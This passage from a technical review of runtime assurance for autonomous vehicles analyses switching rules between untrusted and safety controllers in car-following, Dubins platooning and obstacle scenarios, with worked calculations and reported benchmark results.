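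A lookahead of 0.1 seconds into the safe set does not detect this. At a gap of 8 m, it predicts a gap of 7.4 m and lets the untrusted controller continue. Yet the follower needs 6 m to stop closing and has only 3 m before the ball. Even with immediate full braking, it enters the ball 0.6 seconds later, still closing at 4.2 m/s, and ends up 2 m from the leader. If it instead keeps closing at 6 m/s, the rule doesn't switch until the gap reaches 5.6 m. Even with full braking from there, the follower hits the leader at a closing speed of about 1.5 m/s.

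At constant closing speed, a lookahead of *T* seconds triggers the switch at a gap of *c* + *wT*. This equals the gap the follower needs when *T* = *w*/(2*a*), which is 1 second here. This is half the 2-second braking time, because the average closing speed during braking is half the initial one.

The bang-bang controller does not hold its closing speed, however, which changes the lookahead required. Suppose the follower starts at the leader's speed with a gap of 16 m, and *d* is again 10 m. The follower accelerates, and full braking can save it until the gap shrinks to 10.5 m, when it is closing at 5.7 m/s. The formula gives a lookahead of 0.96 seconds. But if the untrusted controller stays in charge, it accelerates for another half metre and then starts to brake, which delays the follower's entry into the ball until 1.27 seconds after the last chance to switch, but does not prevent it.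 A one-second lookahead along the controller's real path would therefore miss that chance.

### A safety controller that brakes more gently

The calculation so far assumes full braking, which the scenario's safety controller does not always apply. Once the follower is closer than the following distance, the untrusted controller brakes as hard as it can, while the safety controller brakes in proportion to the errors. If the follower is still approaching inside that distance, switching to the safety controller therefore cannot increase the braking and may reduce it. Switching is useful earlier, while the follower is behind the target point and the untrusted controller is accelerating.

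How much this matters depends on the gains. The table shows what happens when a follower just inside the 10 m following distance is closing at 4.5 m/s, again with maximum braking of 3 m/s² and an unsafe radius of 5 m.

| Controller in charge | Initial braking | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted | 3 m/s² | 6.6 m |
| Safety, with *k*₁ = 1 and *k*₂ = 2 | 3 m/s² | 6.6 m |
| Safety, with *k*₁ = 1/16 and *k*₂ = 1/2 | 2.25 m/s² | 3.4 m |

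With the stronger gains, the safety controller initially commands 9 m/s² of braking, which the car limits to 3 m/s². The command stays above this limit until the gap stops shrinking, so the car brakes fully until then. With the weaker gains, the follower enters the unsafe ball even though the car could have braked hard enough to avoid it.

The same state is thus recoverable under one safety controller but not the other. At the target point, the stronger controller can handle closing speeds up to about 5.5 m/s, and the weaker one up to 3.4 m/s. The scenario's definition requires only that the gains be positive, so it does not fix the recoverable set. Two groups could therefore implement the published equations faithfully and still test their switching rules on different problems.

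Jäger and colleagues reduce this dependence by keeping several certified safety controllers. They construct the safe regions at run time to suit the situation and switch between the controllers during a recovery.

### What the three rules achieved

Miller and colleagues ran SimRTA, ReachRTA and RLRTA on three variants of the scenario, which differ in the follower's initial position and speed relative to the leader. They trained RLRTA's network only on variant 1. The table gives the untrusted controller's usage share, then the minimum time to collision with the unsafe ball. A negative time indicates a safety violation.

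| Variant | SimRTA | ReachRTA | RLRTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.8%, 0.34 s | 12.1%, 0.12 s | 54.3%, 0.68 s |
| 2 | 65.8%, **−0.08 s** | 14.8%, **−19 s** | 64.9%, 0.62 s |
| 3 | 67.1%, **−0.58 s** | 18.8%, 0.62 s | 72.2%, 0.63 s |

RLRTA was the only rule without a violation in any variant, including the two it had not seen in training. It also used the untrusted controller about four times as much as ReachRTA did. ReachRTA's percentages match whole counts out of 149 steps, so in variant 1 it used the untrusted controller for only 18 steps. Miller and colleagues say that RLRTA's advantage is larger here than in the other scenarios because the reachable-set computation is more conservative with respect to the unsafe set. SimRTA used the untrusted controller for a large share of the steps in every variant, but this led to violations in variants 2 and 3.

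In a larger test of 100 runs with random parameters, neither RLRTA nor ReachRTA had a violation. The average usage share was 65.3 percent for RLRTA and 19.5 percent for ReachRTA. The follower's mean distance from the leader was 12.3 under RLRTA and 19.5 under ReachRTA.

When Miller and colleagues rewarded the network for time in the target region instead, it kept the follower slightly closer, at a mean distance of 11.6, and used the untrusted controller in only 5.6 percent of steps. Under the scenario's equations, the bang-bang controller repeatedly overshoots the target, whereas the safety controller settles there. Frequent use of the untrusted controller in this scenario therefore does not mean that the follower is performing well.

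All three rules are fast enough for car following. SimRTA took about 0.9 milliseconds per decision, RLRTA 3.6 to 3.9, and ReachRTA 4.9 to 11. In the RTAEval paper, Miller and colleagues report shorter times for a single follower, 0.07 milliseconds for SimRTA and 1.71 for ReachRTA. With five agents, these rose to 0.16 and 5.96 milliseconds, still far below the 50-millisecond time step. The two studies use slightly different versions of SimRTA. RTAEval's sample version checks whether the predicted path crosses the near edge of the unsafe ball, while the later study checks the path against a recoverable set.

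### A violation that the theorem should exclude

The negative times are hard to explain, because Miller and colleagues derived that recoverable set by formula, and lookahead into such a set is provably safe from a start inside it. SimRTA's violations could come from motions that its simulations missed. But ReachRTA, which uses the same set, accounts for every motion that the model permits, and it also had a violation in variant 2.

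Miller and colleagues find the violations unsurprising given their three-state counterexample. But that example concerns lookahead into the safe set, so it doesn't explain a failure with a recoverable set. The violations are also surprising given the 100 random runs, in which ReachRTA never failed.

One possible explanation is that variant 2 starts outside the recoverable set, where the theorem does not guarantee safety. This would also fit RLRTA's success from the same start. In the example with the weaker gains, a lookahead rule would switch to the safety controller immediately, and the follower would enter the ball. A trained network could keep the follower outside the ball by leaving the untrusted controller active while it braked at full force. ReachRTA's low usage share in variant 2 is consistent with this explanation but does not confirm it. An error in the formula for the set, or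 a mismatch between that formula and the simulator's time steps, could produce the same numbers.

An unsafe initial state is easy to overlook. RTAEval's sample code starts the follower 5 units behind the leader and passes 7 as what appears to be the radius of the unsafe ball. If so, the run violates the safety requirement before any controller acts.

Time to collision is a distance divided by a closing speed, so it becomes very large, positive or negative, when the two cars move at almost the same speed. The figure of −19 seconds therefore doesn't mean that ReachRTA's violation was worse than SimRTA's. These figures come from the October 2023 version of the study. A conference version followed in May 2024, *Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2024).

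### The time between two checks

A monitor checks the state at intervals, and the car keeps moving between checks. NASA researchers Slagel, White and colleagues encountered this problem while proving the safety of a simple braking system in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*. Their vehicle starts from rest and must stay at least a distance *D* from a wall at position *W*. The untrusted controller is a black box that may command any positive acceleration up to *A*, and the fallback brakes at *A*. The monitor checks its condition at least once every τ seconds.

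Slagel and colleagues wrote the proof in PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. Their general rule uses a handover condition, which describes the states from which the fallback can take over. To show that the whole system is safe, an engineer proves three things:

1. The starting state is safe and satisfies either the monitor's condition or the handover condition.
2. If the untrusted controller runs under the monitor, the vehicle stays safe, and whenever the monitor's condition fails, the handover condition holds.
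3. From every state that satisfies the handover condition, the fallback keeps the vehicle safe, however long it runs.

The braking vehicle meets the handover condition if it has covered at most half of the available distance *W* − *D* and its speed is at most √(*A*(*W* − *D*)). Stopping from the maximum speed takes exactly the other half. With 24 m available and *A* = 3 m/s², the vehicle can accelerate for 12 m, reach 8.5 m/s and still stop in time.

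The untrusted controller could be a neural network with the same acceleration limit, but the proof does depend on τ. Slagel and colleagues discovered only while working on the proof that it needs a limit on the time between checks. A follow-up, *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024), applies the framework to drone operations and again obtains requirements on how often the sensors must be sampled.

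The same correction applies to car following. In the worst case, the follower just passes a check and then accelerates at full power until the next one. The gap shrinks during the interval, and the follower then has to brake from a higher closing speed, so it needs an extra 2*w*τ + *a*τ² of gap. In the example with a closing speed of 6 m/s, checking every 0.1 seconds raises the required gap from 11 m to 12.2 m, and checking every 0.5 seconds raises it to 17.75 m.

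### When the leader may brake

The constant-speed scenario leaves out the most obvious danger in car following, which is that the leader may brake. It also leaves out cars that cut in. Braking alone is enough to change the mathematics, because the leader's speed no longer drops out of the equations.

*A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (2026) gives a spacing rule for this case, simplified from a published standard of safe driving called responsibility-sensitive safety. If both cars can brake at β and the follower reacts after *t* seconds, the follower needs a gap of

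*s*_min + *vt* + (*v*² − *v*_L²)/(2β),

where *s*_min is the gap that should remain when both have stopped. The last term is the difference between the two stopping distances.

The closing speed is again 6 m/s, with the leader at 20 m/s and the follower at 26 m/s, braking is 3 m/s² and the final gap is 5 m. Even with no reaction time, the follower now needs 51 m instead of 11 m. A reaction time of one second raises this to 77 m. A switching rule that passes the benchmark with a gap of 11 m could therefore be far from safe on a real road.

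Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) use the same difference of squares in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, although their leader moves at a constant 50 km/h. They place a monitor around a faulty cruise controller and require a gap of more than 10 m. The monitor's rules form a hybrid automaton, a set of driving modes, each with its own equations of motion and conditions for entering and staying in it. The monitor can suppress or delay the controller's commands and insert its own, even between the controller's one-second ticks.

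In their worked example, the follower starts 95 m behind the leader at 10 m/s. Without the monitor, the controller's commands eventually bring it within 10 m. With the monitor, the run goes as follows:

- At 1 second, the controller commands acceleration. The gap is 98.9 m, and the automaton permits acceleration only above 100 m, so the monitor delays the command by 0.29 seconds.
- At 5.22 seconds, the gap falls below 100 m again, and the monitor inserts a command to hold the speed.
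- At 9 seconds, the monitor suppresses another command to accelerate.
- At 10.67 seconds, the gap reaches 70 m, and the monitor inserts a command to slow down.

After 15 seconds, the gap was still more than 55 m. The monitor was fast, taking 4.67 milliseconds per event on average, but its caution is a drawback. At 9 seconds, the follower was 79 m behind the leader and closing at 5.5 m/s, and the monitor still did not let it accelerate. If the follower could brake at 3 m/s² and the leader held a constant speed, a gap of 15 m would have been enough.

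Sarwar and colleagues derive the automaton's thresholds from a curve of safe speed against distance. The curve's formula fits a leader that may brake as hard as the follower. This explains some of the caution, because the follower would need about 40 m behind such a leader. Much of the rest probably comes from dividing the curve into four coarse segments, each with its own permitted commands.

### Proofs for a neural driver

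*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves safety when the leader may choose any acceleration within its physical limits at any time. The follower's reaction time and braking force may each vary up to a limit. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion.

The safety condition requires the follower to stop more than a car's length behind the leader, assuming the follower brakes with the weakest braking it can rely on and the leader with the strongest it might use. If both cars are driving at 20 m/s, a leader braking at 5 m/s² stops in 40 m and a follower braking at 3 m/s² stops in 67 m. The follower then needs a gap of 27 m plus a car's length, even if it reacts instantly. If it might accelerate or coast before its next decision, the condition adds a correction for that interval.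 This correction equals the 2*w*τ + *a*τ² of the earlier example when braking and acceleration are equally strong and the leader's speed is constant.

The proof covers trips of any length, provided that a crash is still avoidable at the start. Prebet and colleagues also prove the reverse case, in which the controlled car drives ahead and the fallback accelerates to avoid being hit from behind.

The next test used a neural network that chooses between braking, idling and accelerating. It was trained in highway-env, a driving simulator whose traffic model rarely makes cars brake hard. When the leader made an emergency stop and the follower had weaker brakes, the follower crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs under the network's control. Every run started in a state from which the fallback could have prevented a crash.

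Prebet and colleagues added two kinds of protection based on the proof. A monitor replaced any unsafe action with the fallback's action, while a shield chose the provably safe action that the network rated highest. Both eliminated the crashes and raised the average reward from 5.4 to 16.5. Intervention improved performance in this test because an unprotected network that crashes earns little reward.

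Retraining also prevented crashes in tests without removing all unsafe behavior. Prebet and colleagues trained a smaller network with frequent emergency stops, and it drove 1,000 test runs behind a braking leader without a crash. But an exhaustive search of its inputs found 11,059 regions in which it chose an unsafe action. Simulations starting from those regions produced 8,713 crashes behind a braking leader and 4,852 in normal traffic. Since 1,000 crash-free runs did not reveal these failures, RLRTA's 100 crash-free runs are weak evidence that it is safe from every starting state.

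Prebet and colleagues also found faults in the simulator. In its default configuration, the "brake" command only lowers the car's target speed by one step. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s gets a new target of 15 m/s, so it still speeds up. They changed this setting before training their networks.

A second fault was that the simulator advanced the cars in time steps that were too coarse. In 221 of the crashes found with the retrained network, the car crashed even if it made an emergency stop, which the proof rules out. In a case that Prebet and colleagues examined, the crash disappeared with finer steps. RTAEval's sample code has the same weakness, because it moves the car at its old speed for a whole step before slowing it. With steps of 0.05 seconds, removing a closing speed of 6 m/s at 3 m/s² takes 6.15 m instead of 6 m. A follower that begins to brake at exactly 11 m would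 enter the unsafe ball in the simulation, although according to the formula it should stop on the boundary.

### Delay and disturbance

Real brakes respond late, and sensors and models have small errors. In *One Stack, Diverse Vehicles*, Nenchev (2025) includes these effects and asks whether the same cruise control software is safe on three different vehicles. All three can brake at 4 m/s², and their commands take effect after 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 seconds respectively. The leader may brake at up to 1 m/s² or accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s². The follower must keep a gap of at least 5 m and at least the distance it would travel in 0.9 seconds at its current speed.

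For each vehicle, Nenchev computes the largest robust controlled invariant set. From every state in this set, some command keeps the vehicle in the set for any leader behavior and disturbances within their limits. Unlike a recoverable set, this set does not depend on the safety controller's gains. However, a switching rule that uses it needs a fallback that finds those commands.

With delay and disturbance in the model, the set no longer has a simple formula like the one for braking distance. The three sets have 3,642 to 9,460 linear inequalities, and each took 7.5 to 29.5 minutes to compute. The sets are computed in advance, and Nenchev suggests using them to supervise existing cruise controllers on the road.

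He then checked two controllers against the sets. The conventional controller, which plans several steps ahead, passed on the vehicles with delays of 0.1 and 0.2 seconds but failed on the one with a delay of 0.4 seconds. A neural network with 30 hidden neurons passed only on the vehicle with the shortest delay. That vehicle had a shorter sensor range than the one with the 0.2-second delay, so Nenchev concludes that delay mattered more than range. In every failure, the follower braked too little behind a braking leader.

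The method becomes harder to apply as the model becomes more realistic. Each additional step of delay adds a variable to the state, because the monitor must track commands that the car has received but not yet carried out. If the disturbances are large enough, the invariant set can be empty, which means no controller can guarantee safety from any starting state.

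## Following a leader on a curved path: the Dubins platooning scenario

In the second scenario of the series by Miller and colleagues, both vehicles move in a plane and have to steer. Because a Dubins vehicle moves only in the direction it faces, it cannot slide sideways out of trouble. The follower's state consists of its position (*x*, *y*), heading ψ and speed *v*. Its controllers command a turning rate ω and an acceleration *a*:

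- Position: d*x*/d*t* = *v* cos ψ and d*y*/d*t* = *v* sin ψ.
- Heading and speed: dψ/d*t* = ω and d*v*/d*t* = *a*.

The leader drives in circles. The follower aims for the point a distance *d* directly behind it,

(*x*_L − *d* cos ψ_L, *y*_L − *d* sin ψ_L),

and tries to match the leader's heading and speed there. The unsafe set is again a ball of radius *c* around the leader.

These equations are nonlinear, and they couple steering to speed. A vehicle moving at speed *v* and turning at rate ω drives a circle of radius *v*/ω. At 0.2 radians per second, that radius is 100 m at 20 m/s and 125 m at 25 m/s. A follower that speeds up to close a gap therefore follows a wider curve unless it also turns faster.

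### A target that moves differently from the leader

The follower can settle exactly on its target in car following, but not on a curve. Suppose the leader drives a circle of radius 100 m at 20 m/s, and the target is 40 m straight behind it. The target then lies outside the circle, 107.7 m from the centre. It turns with the leader, moving at 21.5 m/s in a direction 22 degrees from the leader's heading.

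The follower, however, is supposed to match the leader's heading and speed of 20 m/s. If it met all these requirements at once, it would immediately start to drift away from the target, so some tracking error always remains. This error grows with the ratio of *d* to the radius of the circle.

### The tracking controller

The untrusted controller comes from mobile robotics. Kanayama, Kimura and colleagues (1990), in *A Stable Tracking Control Method for an Autonomous Mobile Robot*, express the error in the vehicle's own frame. With the subscript T for the target, the target's distance ahead, its distance to the left and the difference in heading are:

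- *e*_x = (*x*_T − *x*) cos ψ + (*y*_T − *y*) sin ψ
- *e*_y = −(*x*_T − *x*) sin ψ + (*y*_T − *y*) cos ψ
- *e*_ψ = ψ_T − ψ

This frame separates what the vehicle can correct directly from what it can't. A change of speed removes an error ahead, but to remove a sideways error the vehicle must first turn and then drive. The control rule is:

- *v* = *v*_T cos *e*_ψ + *K*_x *e*_x
- ω = ω_T + *v*_T (*K*_y *e*_y + *K*_ψ sin *e*_ψ)

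The gains *K* are positive constants. The first term in each line copies the target's motion, and the other terms correct errors. If the target is to the left, the vehicle turns left, and the heading term then straightens it out as it approaches the target's path.

Kanayama and colleagues prove stability with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy in a system with friction. It is zero when there is no error, positive otherwise, and never increases. Theirs is

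*V* = ½(*e*_x² + *e*_y²) + (1 − cos *e*_ψ)/*K*_y.

Under the control rule, the terms that mix sideways error and heading cancel, which leaves

d*V*/d*t* = −*K*_x *e*_x² − (*v*_T *K*_ψ/*K*_y) sin² *e*_ψ.

Neither term can be positive while the target moves forwards. This expression does not include the sideways error, so we need a second argument to show that it vanishes too. Kanayama and colleagues linearise the equations near zero error and show that small errors die out if the target's speed and turning rate change slowly enough. If the target stops, *v*_T is zero and both steering corrections disappear.

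The robot Yamabico-11 used *K*_ψ² = 4*K*_y, which gives the fastest correction without oscillation. At 30 cm/s, it stayed within about 2 mm of its target. Its speed and acceleration had to be capped to stop the wheels from slipping, and these caps slowed the corrections.

Fan, Miller and Mitra (2020), in *Fast and Guaranteed Safe Controller Synthesis for Nonlinear Vehicle Models*, turn the Lyapunov function into a bound on distance. If the vehicle starts within ℓ of its target, *V* is at most ℓ²/2 + 2/*K*_y, whatever the heading. Since *V* never increases, the vehicle always stays within

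√(ℓ² + 4/*K*_y)

of the target. Take the target 40 m behind the leader and an unsafe radius of 20 m, so that the ball begins 20 m from the target. For a follower that starts 10 m off target, a gain of *K*_y = 0.02 per square metre gives a bound of 17.3 m, which rules out a violation. With half that gain, the bound is 22.4 m and rules out nothing.

This controller is treated as untrusted because its convergence proof assumes that the target moves as a vehicle could and that the follower reaches a commanded speed instantly. Neither assumption holds in the Dubins scenario. On every curve, the target moves in a way that a vehicle could not, and the follower commands acceleration, so its speed lags. Convergence also does not guarantee a safe route. A follower that starts in front of the leader may drive straight through the unsafe ball on its way to the target.

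### A fallback that keeps its speed

The safety controller steers in a similar way but does not accelerate to catch up. Miller and colleagues state in their description of the aircraft scenario that the planar safety controllers set the acceleration to zero, so the follower keeps the speed it had at the switch.

The safety controller is a weak fallback for a follower that is already too fast. The paper gives an acceleration formula only for the aircraft, *k*₃(*v*_L − *v*), and describes the aircraft controller as the planar one with a pitch command added. If the planar controller uses the same formula, it brakes whenever the follower is faster than the leader, and switching to the safety controller ends that braking.

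The effect is easiest to see on a straight course. Suppose the leader drives at 20 m/s and the follower is directly behind it at 25 m/s. The fallback has no sideways or heading error to correct, so it drives straight on and closes at 5 m/s. From a gap of 40 m, it enters the 20 m ball after 4 seconds. No gap is large enough to make such a state recoverable here, although one always existed in car following.

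In RTAEval's own Dubins scenario, by contrast, Miller and colleagues use a safety controller that decelerates. The two scenarios would therefore have different recoverable sets even without the building that RTAEval adds.

The follower also cannot simply stop. An aircraft needs airspeed to stay up, so it must be moving in every state in its recoverable set. Even a car that stopped on the leader's circle would be safe only temporarily, because the leader comes round again every 31 seconds. RTAEval's 20-second runs would end before the leader returned.

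### Cutting inside the turn

A follower can also enter the ball without driving faster than the leader. This happens, for example, when both drive at 20 m/s, the leader on its 100 m circle and the follower on a 90 m circle with the same centre, starting 40 m apart.

The two vehicles travel at the same speed, but the follower's circle is smaller, so it turns at 0.222 rad/s while the leader turns at 0.200 rad/s. The distance between them shrinks at about 2 m/s, and the follower enters the 20 m ball after 10.3 seconds.

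A prediction that extends both headings as straight lines misses this, because it has the two vehicles pass no closer than 38.8 m and then separate. A time to collision calculated this way would indicate no danger at the start of a run that ends in a violation, so any useful lookahead in this scenario has to simulate the turn.

In this case too, a fallback that keeps its speed needs far more room than one that brakes. A follower that brakes at 2 m/s² slows to 18 m/s in one second, which on the inner circle is exactly enough to stop gaining on the leader. It uses less than 1 m of the gap, so the switch can wait until the follower is almost at the ball. A follower that keeps its speed must instead lengthen its path by steering outwards, towards the leader's own track, and it continues to gain on the leader until it gets there.

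### What happened in the simulations

Miller and colleagues again ran three variants with different starting positions and speeds, and trained RLRTA only on the first. None of the three rules had a violation. The table gives the usage share and the minimum time to collision in milliseconds.

| Variant | SimRTA | ReachRTA | RLRTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69%, 122 ms | 35.6%, 153 ms | 53.3%, 86 ms |
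| 2 | 67%, 111 ms | 19.9%, 154 ms | 49.0%, 90 ms |
| 3 | 65%, 115 ms | 23.9%, 179 ms | 48.3%, 104 ms |

SimRTA did better than RLRTA on both measures in every variant, using the untrusted controller more and keeping a slightly larger margin. RLRTA therefore improved usage only relative to ReachRTA. But three runs without a failure are weak evidence for SimRTA, which failed in two of the three car-following variants.

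The margins are small for all three rules. With RTAEval's time step of 0.05 seconds, 86 to 179 milliseconds correspond to fewer than four decisions. Miller and colleagues deliberately built the scenarios so that the follower tracks the leader closely and at fairly high speed.

They also ran 100 simulations with random parameters, in which they compared RLRTA with ReachRTA but left out SimRTA. Again there were no violations.

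| Rule | Usage share | Mean distance from leader |
|---|---|---|
| RLRTA, rewarded for using the untrusted controller | 56.6% | 176.9 |
| RLRTA, rewarded for time in the target region | 13.3% | 222.8 |
| ReachRTA | 7.4% | 99.0 |

ReachRTA's usage share was much lower than in any of the three variants, so those variants make it look better than it is. It also kept the follower closest to the leader. These two results may reinforce each other, because more predicted paths touch the ball when the follower is near it, and the rule then switches more often. Oddly, the network rewarded for time in the target region was farthest away on average, but mean distance is a poor proxy for time in the region because a long approach can dominate the average.

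Computing reachable sets took much longer in this scenario than in car following. ReachRTA needed 38 to 40 milliseconds per decision, up from 5 to 11, and would use most of a 50-millisecond step. SimRTA needed about 7 milliseconds and RLRTA about 3.5.

RLRTA was that fast even though this scenario required its largest network. The network has layers of 1,024 units and 2.1 million trainable parameters, more than three times as many as in any other scenario. Miller and colleagues note that a more complex scenario does not necessarily need a more complex switching policy, and their results suggest that obstacles can make the policy simpler. With obstacles, the two rewards led to nearly the same usage share, from which Miller and colleagues conclude that safety almost entirely dictated the policy. Without obstacles, the share ranged from 13 to 57 percent depending on the reward, so safety left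 more of the switching decisions open.

### Rare starting positions

The retrained neural driver in the car-following scenario showed that random tests can miss the starting positions that matter most. Yu and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning*, on a set of tasks that includes Dubins driving. They train a policy to drive safely by itself rather than to switch between two controllers, but the sampling problem is the same. Reinforcement learning improves average performance over the starting states it samples, so a rarely sampled state has little effect on the average.

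In the Dubins task, the hardest starts require the car to squeeze through a tight gap, and starts in which it must overtake to avoid a crash are extremely rare. A policy trained with an existing method for choosing training cases crashed on such a start. A policy trained with the paper's own method, feasibility-guided exploration, stayed safe because its training included this case far more often.

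If the dynamics are deterministic, one safe run proves that a starting state is survivable, but a crash may only mean that the policy is still bad. So and colleagues use this difference to train a classifier, then give the policy extra training on states not yet known to be survivable and on survivable states it currently handles poorly. Removing either group of states from the extra training made the results on the Dubins task clearly worse. RLRTA had no such extra training because it trained on a single variant.

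### Rejoining a formation

A real wingman has to stay in formation with the lead aircraft as well as stay out of the ball. Ravaioli, Cunningham and colleagues made formation flying a benchmark in *SafeRL*, a code library for training controllers with runtime assurance built in. In its rejoin task, a wingman must enter a region fixed to the lead aircraft's position and orientation and remain there. The learner controls throttle and heading in the planar version, and the three-dimensional version adds flight angle and roll.

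Miller and colleagues trained RLRTA with this library, and their reward for time in the target region follows the same idea. In the rejoin task, however, the learner flies the aircraft, whereas RLRTA only picks which of two finished controllers flies it. The criteria for success also differ, so a wingman that always stays well behind the leader passes the Dubins safety test without a violation but fails the rejoin task.

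*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) analyses the hazards of attempting the rejoin task with real aircraft. In "Have Leash", the hypothetical flight test it examines, a neural network steers an uncrewed wingman into formation with a crewed lead. The analysis aims to find the design requirements before anyone builds the system. The runtime assurance system would monitor both aircraft and the network's output, and would intervene to prevent a collision or to keep the wingman inside a permitted area. These two goals can conflict, because turning away from the lead may take the wingman towards the boundary.

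### From two vehicles to a platoon

Researchers use the Dubins setup to study platooning, but a test with one leader and one follower leaves out the characteristic danger of a road platoon, which is that a disturbance such as braking can grow as each vehicle reacts to the one ahead. A platoon is string stable if such disturbances do not grow from the first vehicle to the last.

Suppose each follower's spacing error is 10 percent larger than that of the follower ahead. If the first follower comes 2 m too close to the leader, the eleventh comes 5.2 m too close to the vehicle in front of it. If the intended gap is 5 m, the eleventh follower crashes, but a two-vehicle test would record only the first follower's 2 m error. Runtime assurance may add to the problem, because every sudden switch to a braking fallback creates a new disturbance for the vehicles behind.

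String stability does not guarantee safety. Chen and Cetinkaya (2025), in *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis*, simulate platoons in which each vehicle combines its own spacing error with the acceleration that the vehicle ahead transmits by radio. They drop messages during sudden braking and measure the smallest gap over the whole manoeuvre. Among controller settings that all guarantee string stability, some kept clearly safer gaps than others, and some saved fuel but left smaller gaps.

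Their simulator also addresses the coarse time steps that affected the car-following tests. It sizes each step so that the error in the calculated gap stays below a set limit, even between steps. This bounds the numerical error but does not guarantee that the platoon is safe.

Tests on real vehicles so far cover only parts of this problem. In the European ENSEMBLE project, which Chen and Cetinkaya cite, seven truck manufacturers demonstrated a mixed-brand platoon on test tracks and public roads. *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025) reports stable following in simulation and on real vehicles, with some variation in spacing, but leaves lost and delayed messages to future work. It studies the platoon controller alone, without a monitor to override it.

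Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, put a safety filter on a real platoon of miniature race cars. They studied cars that join or leave while the platoon is moving. A fast car that arrives at the tail may already be closer than the limits allow, which leaves an ordinary predictive filter with no admissible command. Their filter accepts a temporary breach of the limits if it can guarantee a return to safety.

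The filter gives each car a score that is zero when the car is safe and rises with the size of the safety breach. Individual scores may rise as long as the total falls at each step, since a safe car may have to give up some of its own margin to make room for another. If the joining car's score drops from 4 to 2 while that of the car ahead rises from 0 to 1, the total drops from 4 to 3, so the filter allows the manoeuvre. Ohnemus and colleagues prove that the platoon then returns to the safe set if the model is exact and the total starts below a certain limit. Predicting several steps ahead raises that limit.

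In real-time experiments with the cars, the filter corrected unsafe commands from an aggressive controller and brought the platoon back to safety without a collision. The filter is designed to run on the cars themselves, each exchanging data only with its neighbours. The guarantee assumes that neighbours can communicate in both directions and that the network connects the whole platoon, so it does not cover lost messages.

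## Adding obstacles: when the fallback needs somewhere to go

When the leader is the only thing to avoid, a follower that drops far enough back is out of danger. With a fixed obstacle, dropping back no longer guarantees safety, because the same position behind the leader can be safe on one part of the leader's circle and lead into a wall on another. A switching rule must therefore also use the vehicles' absolute positions.

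When obstacles are added, the safety controller needs its own route. In the plain Dubins scenario, it steers toward a point behind the leader. If a building stands between the follower and that point, switching to the safety controller causes a crash.

The latest safe point to switch to the fallback depends on which way the fallback turns. Suppose a follower drives at 20 m/s and can turn at up to 0.5 radians per second, so its tightest circle has a radius of 40 m. It is heading straight for a wall that extends 10 m to the right of its path and 20 m to the left. A right turn clears the wall if it begins at least 26.5 m away, while a left turn must begin at least 34.6 m away. If the switch happens at 30 m, only a fallback that turns right avoids the wall.

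If the leader is on the right, the right turn may take the follower into the unsafe ball. The follower could have avoided either the wall or the leader alone, but it can't avoid both. A switching rule that checks each danger separately, with a different escape route for each, would not detect this conflict.

### The Dubins scenario with an obstacle

Miller and colleagues keep the Dubins scenario but put a rectangular obstacle in the follower's path. The unsafe set contains both the obstacle and the ball around the leader. The safety controller tracks a different reference point, chosen so that the follower avoids the obstacle. They give no further detail about this point, although its position affects which states are recoverable, as in the wall example.

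None of the three rules was violated. The table gives the usage share and the minimum time to collision for three sets of starting conditions.

| Variant | SimRTA | ReachRTA | RLRTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6%, 47 ms | 77.9%, 32 ms | 52.8%, 194 ms |
| 2 | 51.3%, 62 ms | 76.4%, 76 ms | 48.8%, 179 ms |
| 3 | 51.6%, 34 ms | 76.4%, 40 ms | 54.0%, 208 ms |

ReachRTA had by far the highest usage share, though it had the lowest in the plain Dubins scenario, at 20 to 36 percent. Its check is stricter than SimRTA's, but a stricter check can lead to higher usage because each rule steers the vehicle through different states. The result also held in 100 runs with random parameters, where ReachRTA used the untrusted controller 77.9 percent of the time and RLRTA 52.5 percent, again without a violation.

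ReachRTA had no violations in the random runs and kept the untrusted controller in charge 50% longer than RLRTA did, so RLRTA had room to improve. This casts doubt on Miller and colleagues' view that safety almost entirely dictated RLRTA's policy here. Their other explanation, imperfect training, fits the results better.

The high usage share came with small margins. With the 50-millisecond time step used in RTAEval, ReachRTA and SimRTA came within about one decision of a collision, while RLRTA stayed about four decisions away. ReachRTA took 92 to 97 milliseconds per decision on a laptop, which is too slow for that time step. SimRTA took 27 to 28 milliseconds, about four times as long as without the obstacle, and RLRTA still took less than 4.

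### Fallbacks that lead through the danger

A fallback with a fixed destination can be a poor guide to whether the untrusted controller is safe. Kim and colleagues show this in three simulations that compare backup control barrier functions, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper. Of these methods, only gatekeeper also considers switching to the fallback later.

Their first simulation is a double integrator in the plane, with a maximum acceleration of 0.5 m/s² along each axis and a disc-shaped obstacle centred at the origin. The untrusted controller follows the line *y* = 2, above the disc, and the fallback drives to the line *y* = −2, below it. For a vehicle moving along the upper line at 2 m/s, the fastest possible descent takes 5.7 seconds and carries it 11.3 m forward if its forward speed stays the same. If the disc's centre is 5.7 m ahead when the descent begins, the vehicle hits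 the disc. It could avoid the disc by passing above it before descending.

Kim and colleagues mapped the positions in which each method lets the untrusted controller act without intervention at this speed. The region for gatekeeper was visibly larger, because shielding and barrier functions rejected many positions from which a later switch would have been safe. For comparison, they also computed the largest set of states from which at least one controller could stay safe. This is feasible with four state variables, but the computation required rises steeply as more are added.

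#### A hallway with a place to hide

The second simulation places a robot in a narrow hallway with a recess in the side wall. An obstacle as wide as the hallway moves through it at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed, and reappears at the left end after each pass. The untrusted controller drives the robot down the middle towards a goal. The fallback drives the robot to the recess and keeps it there, or keeps it near the goal if it has already arrived.

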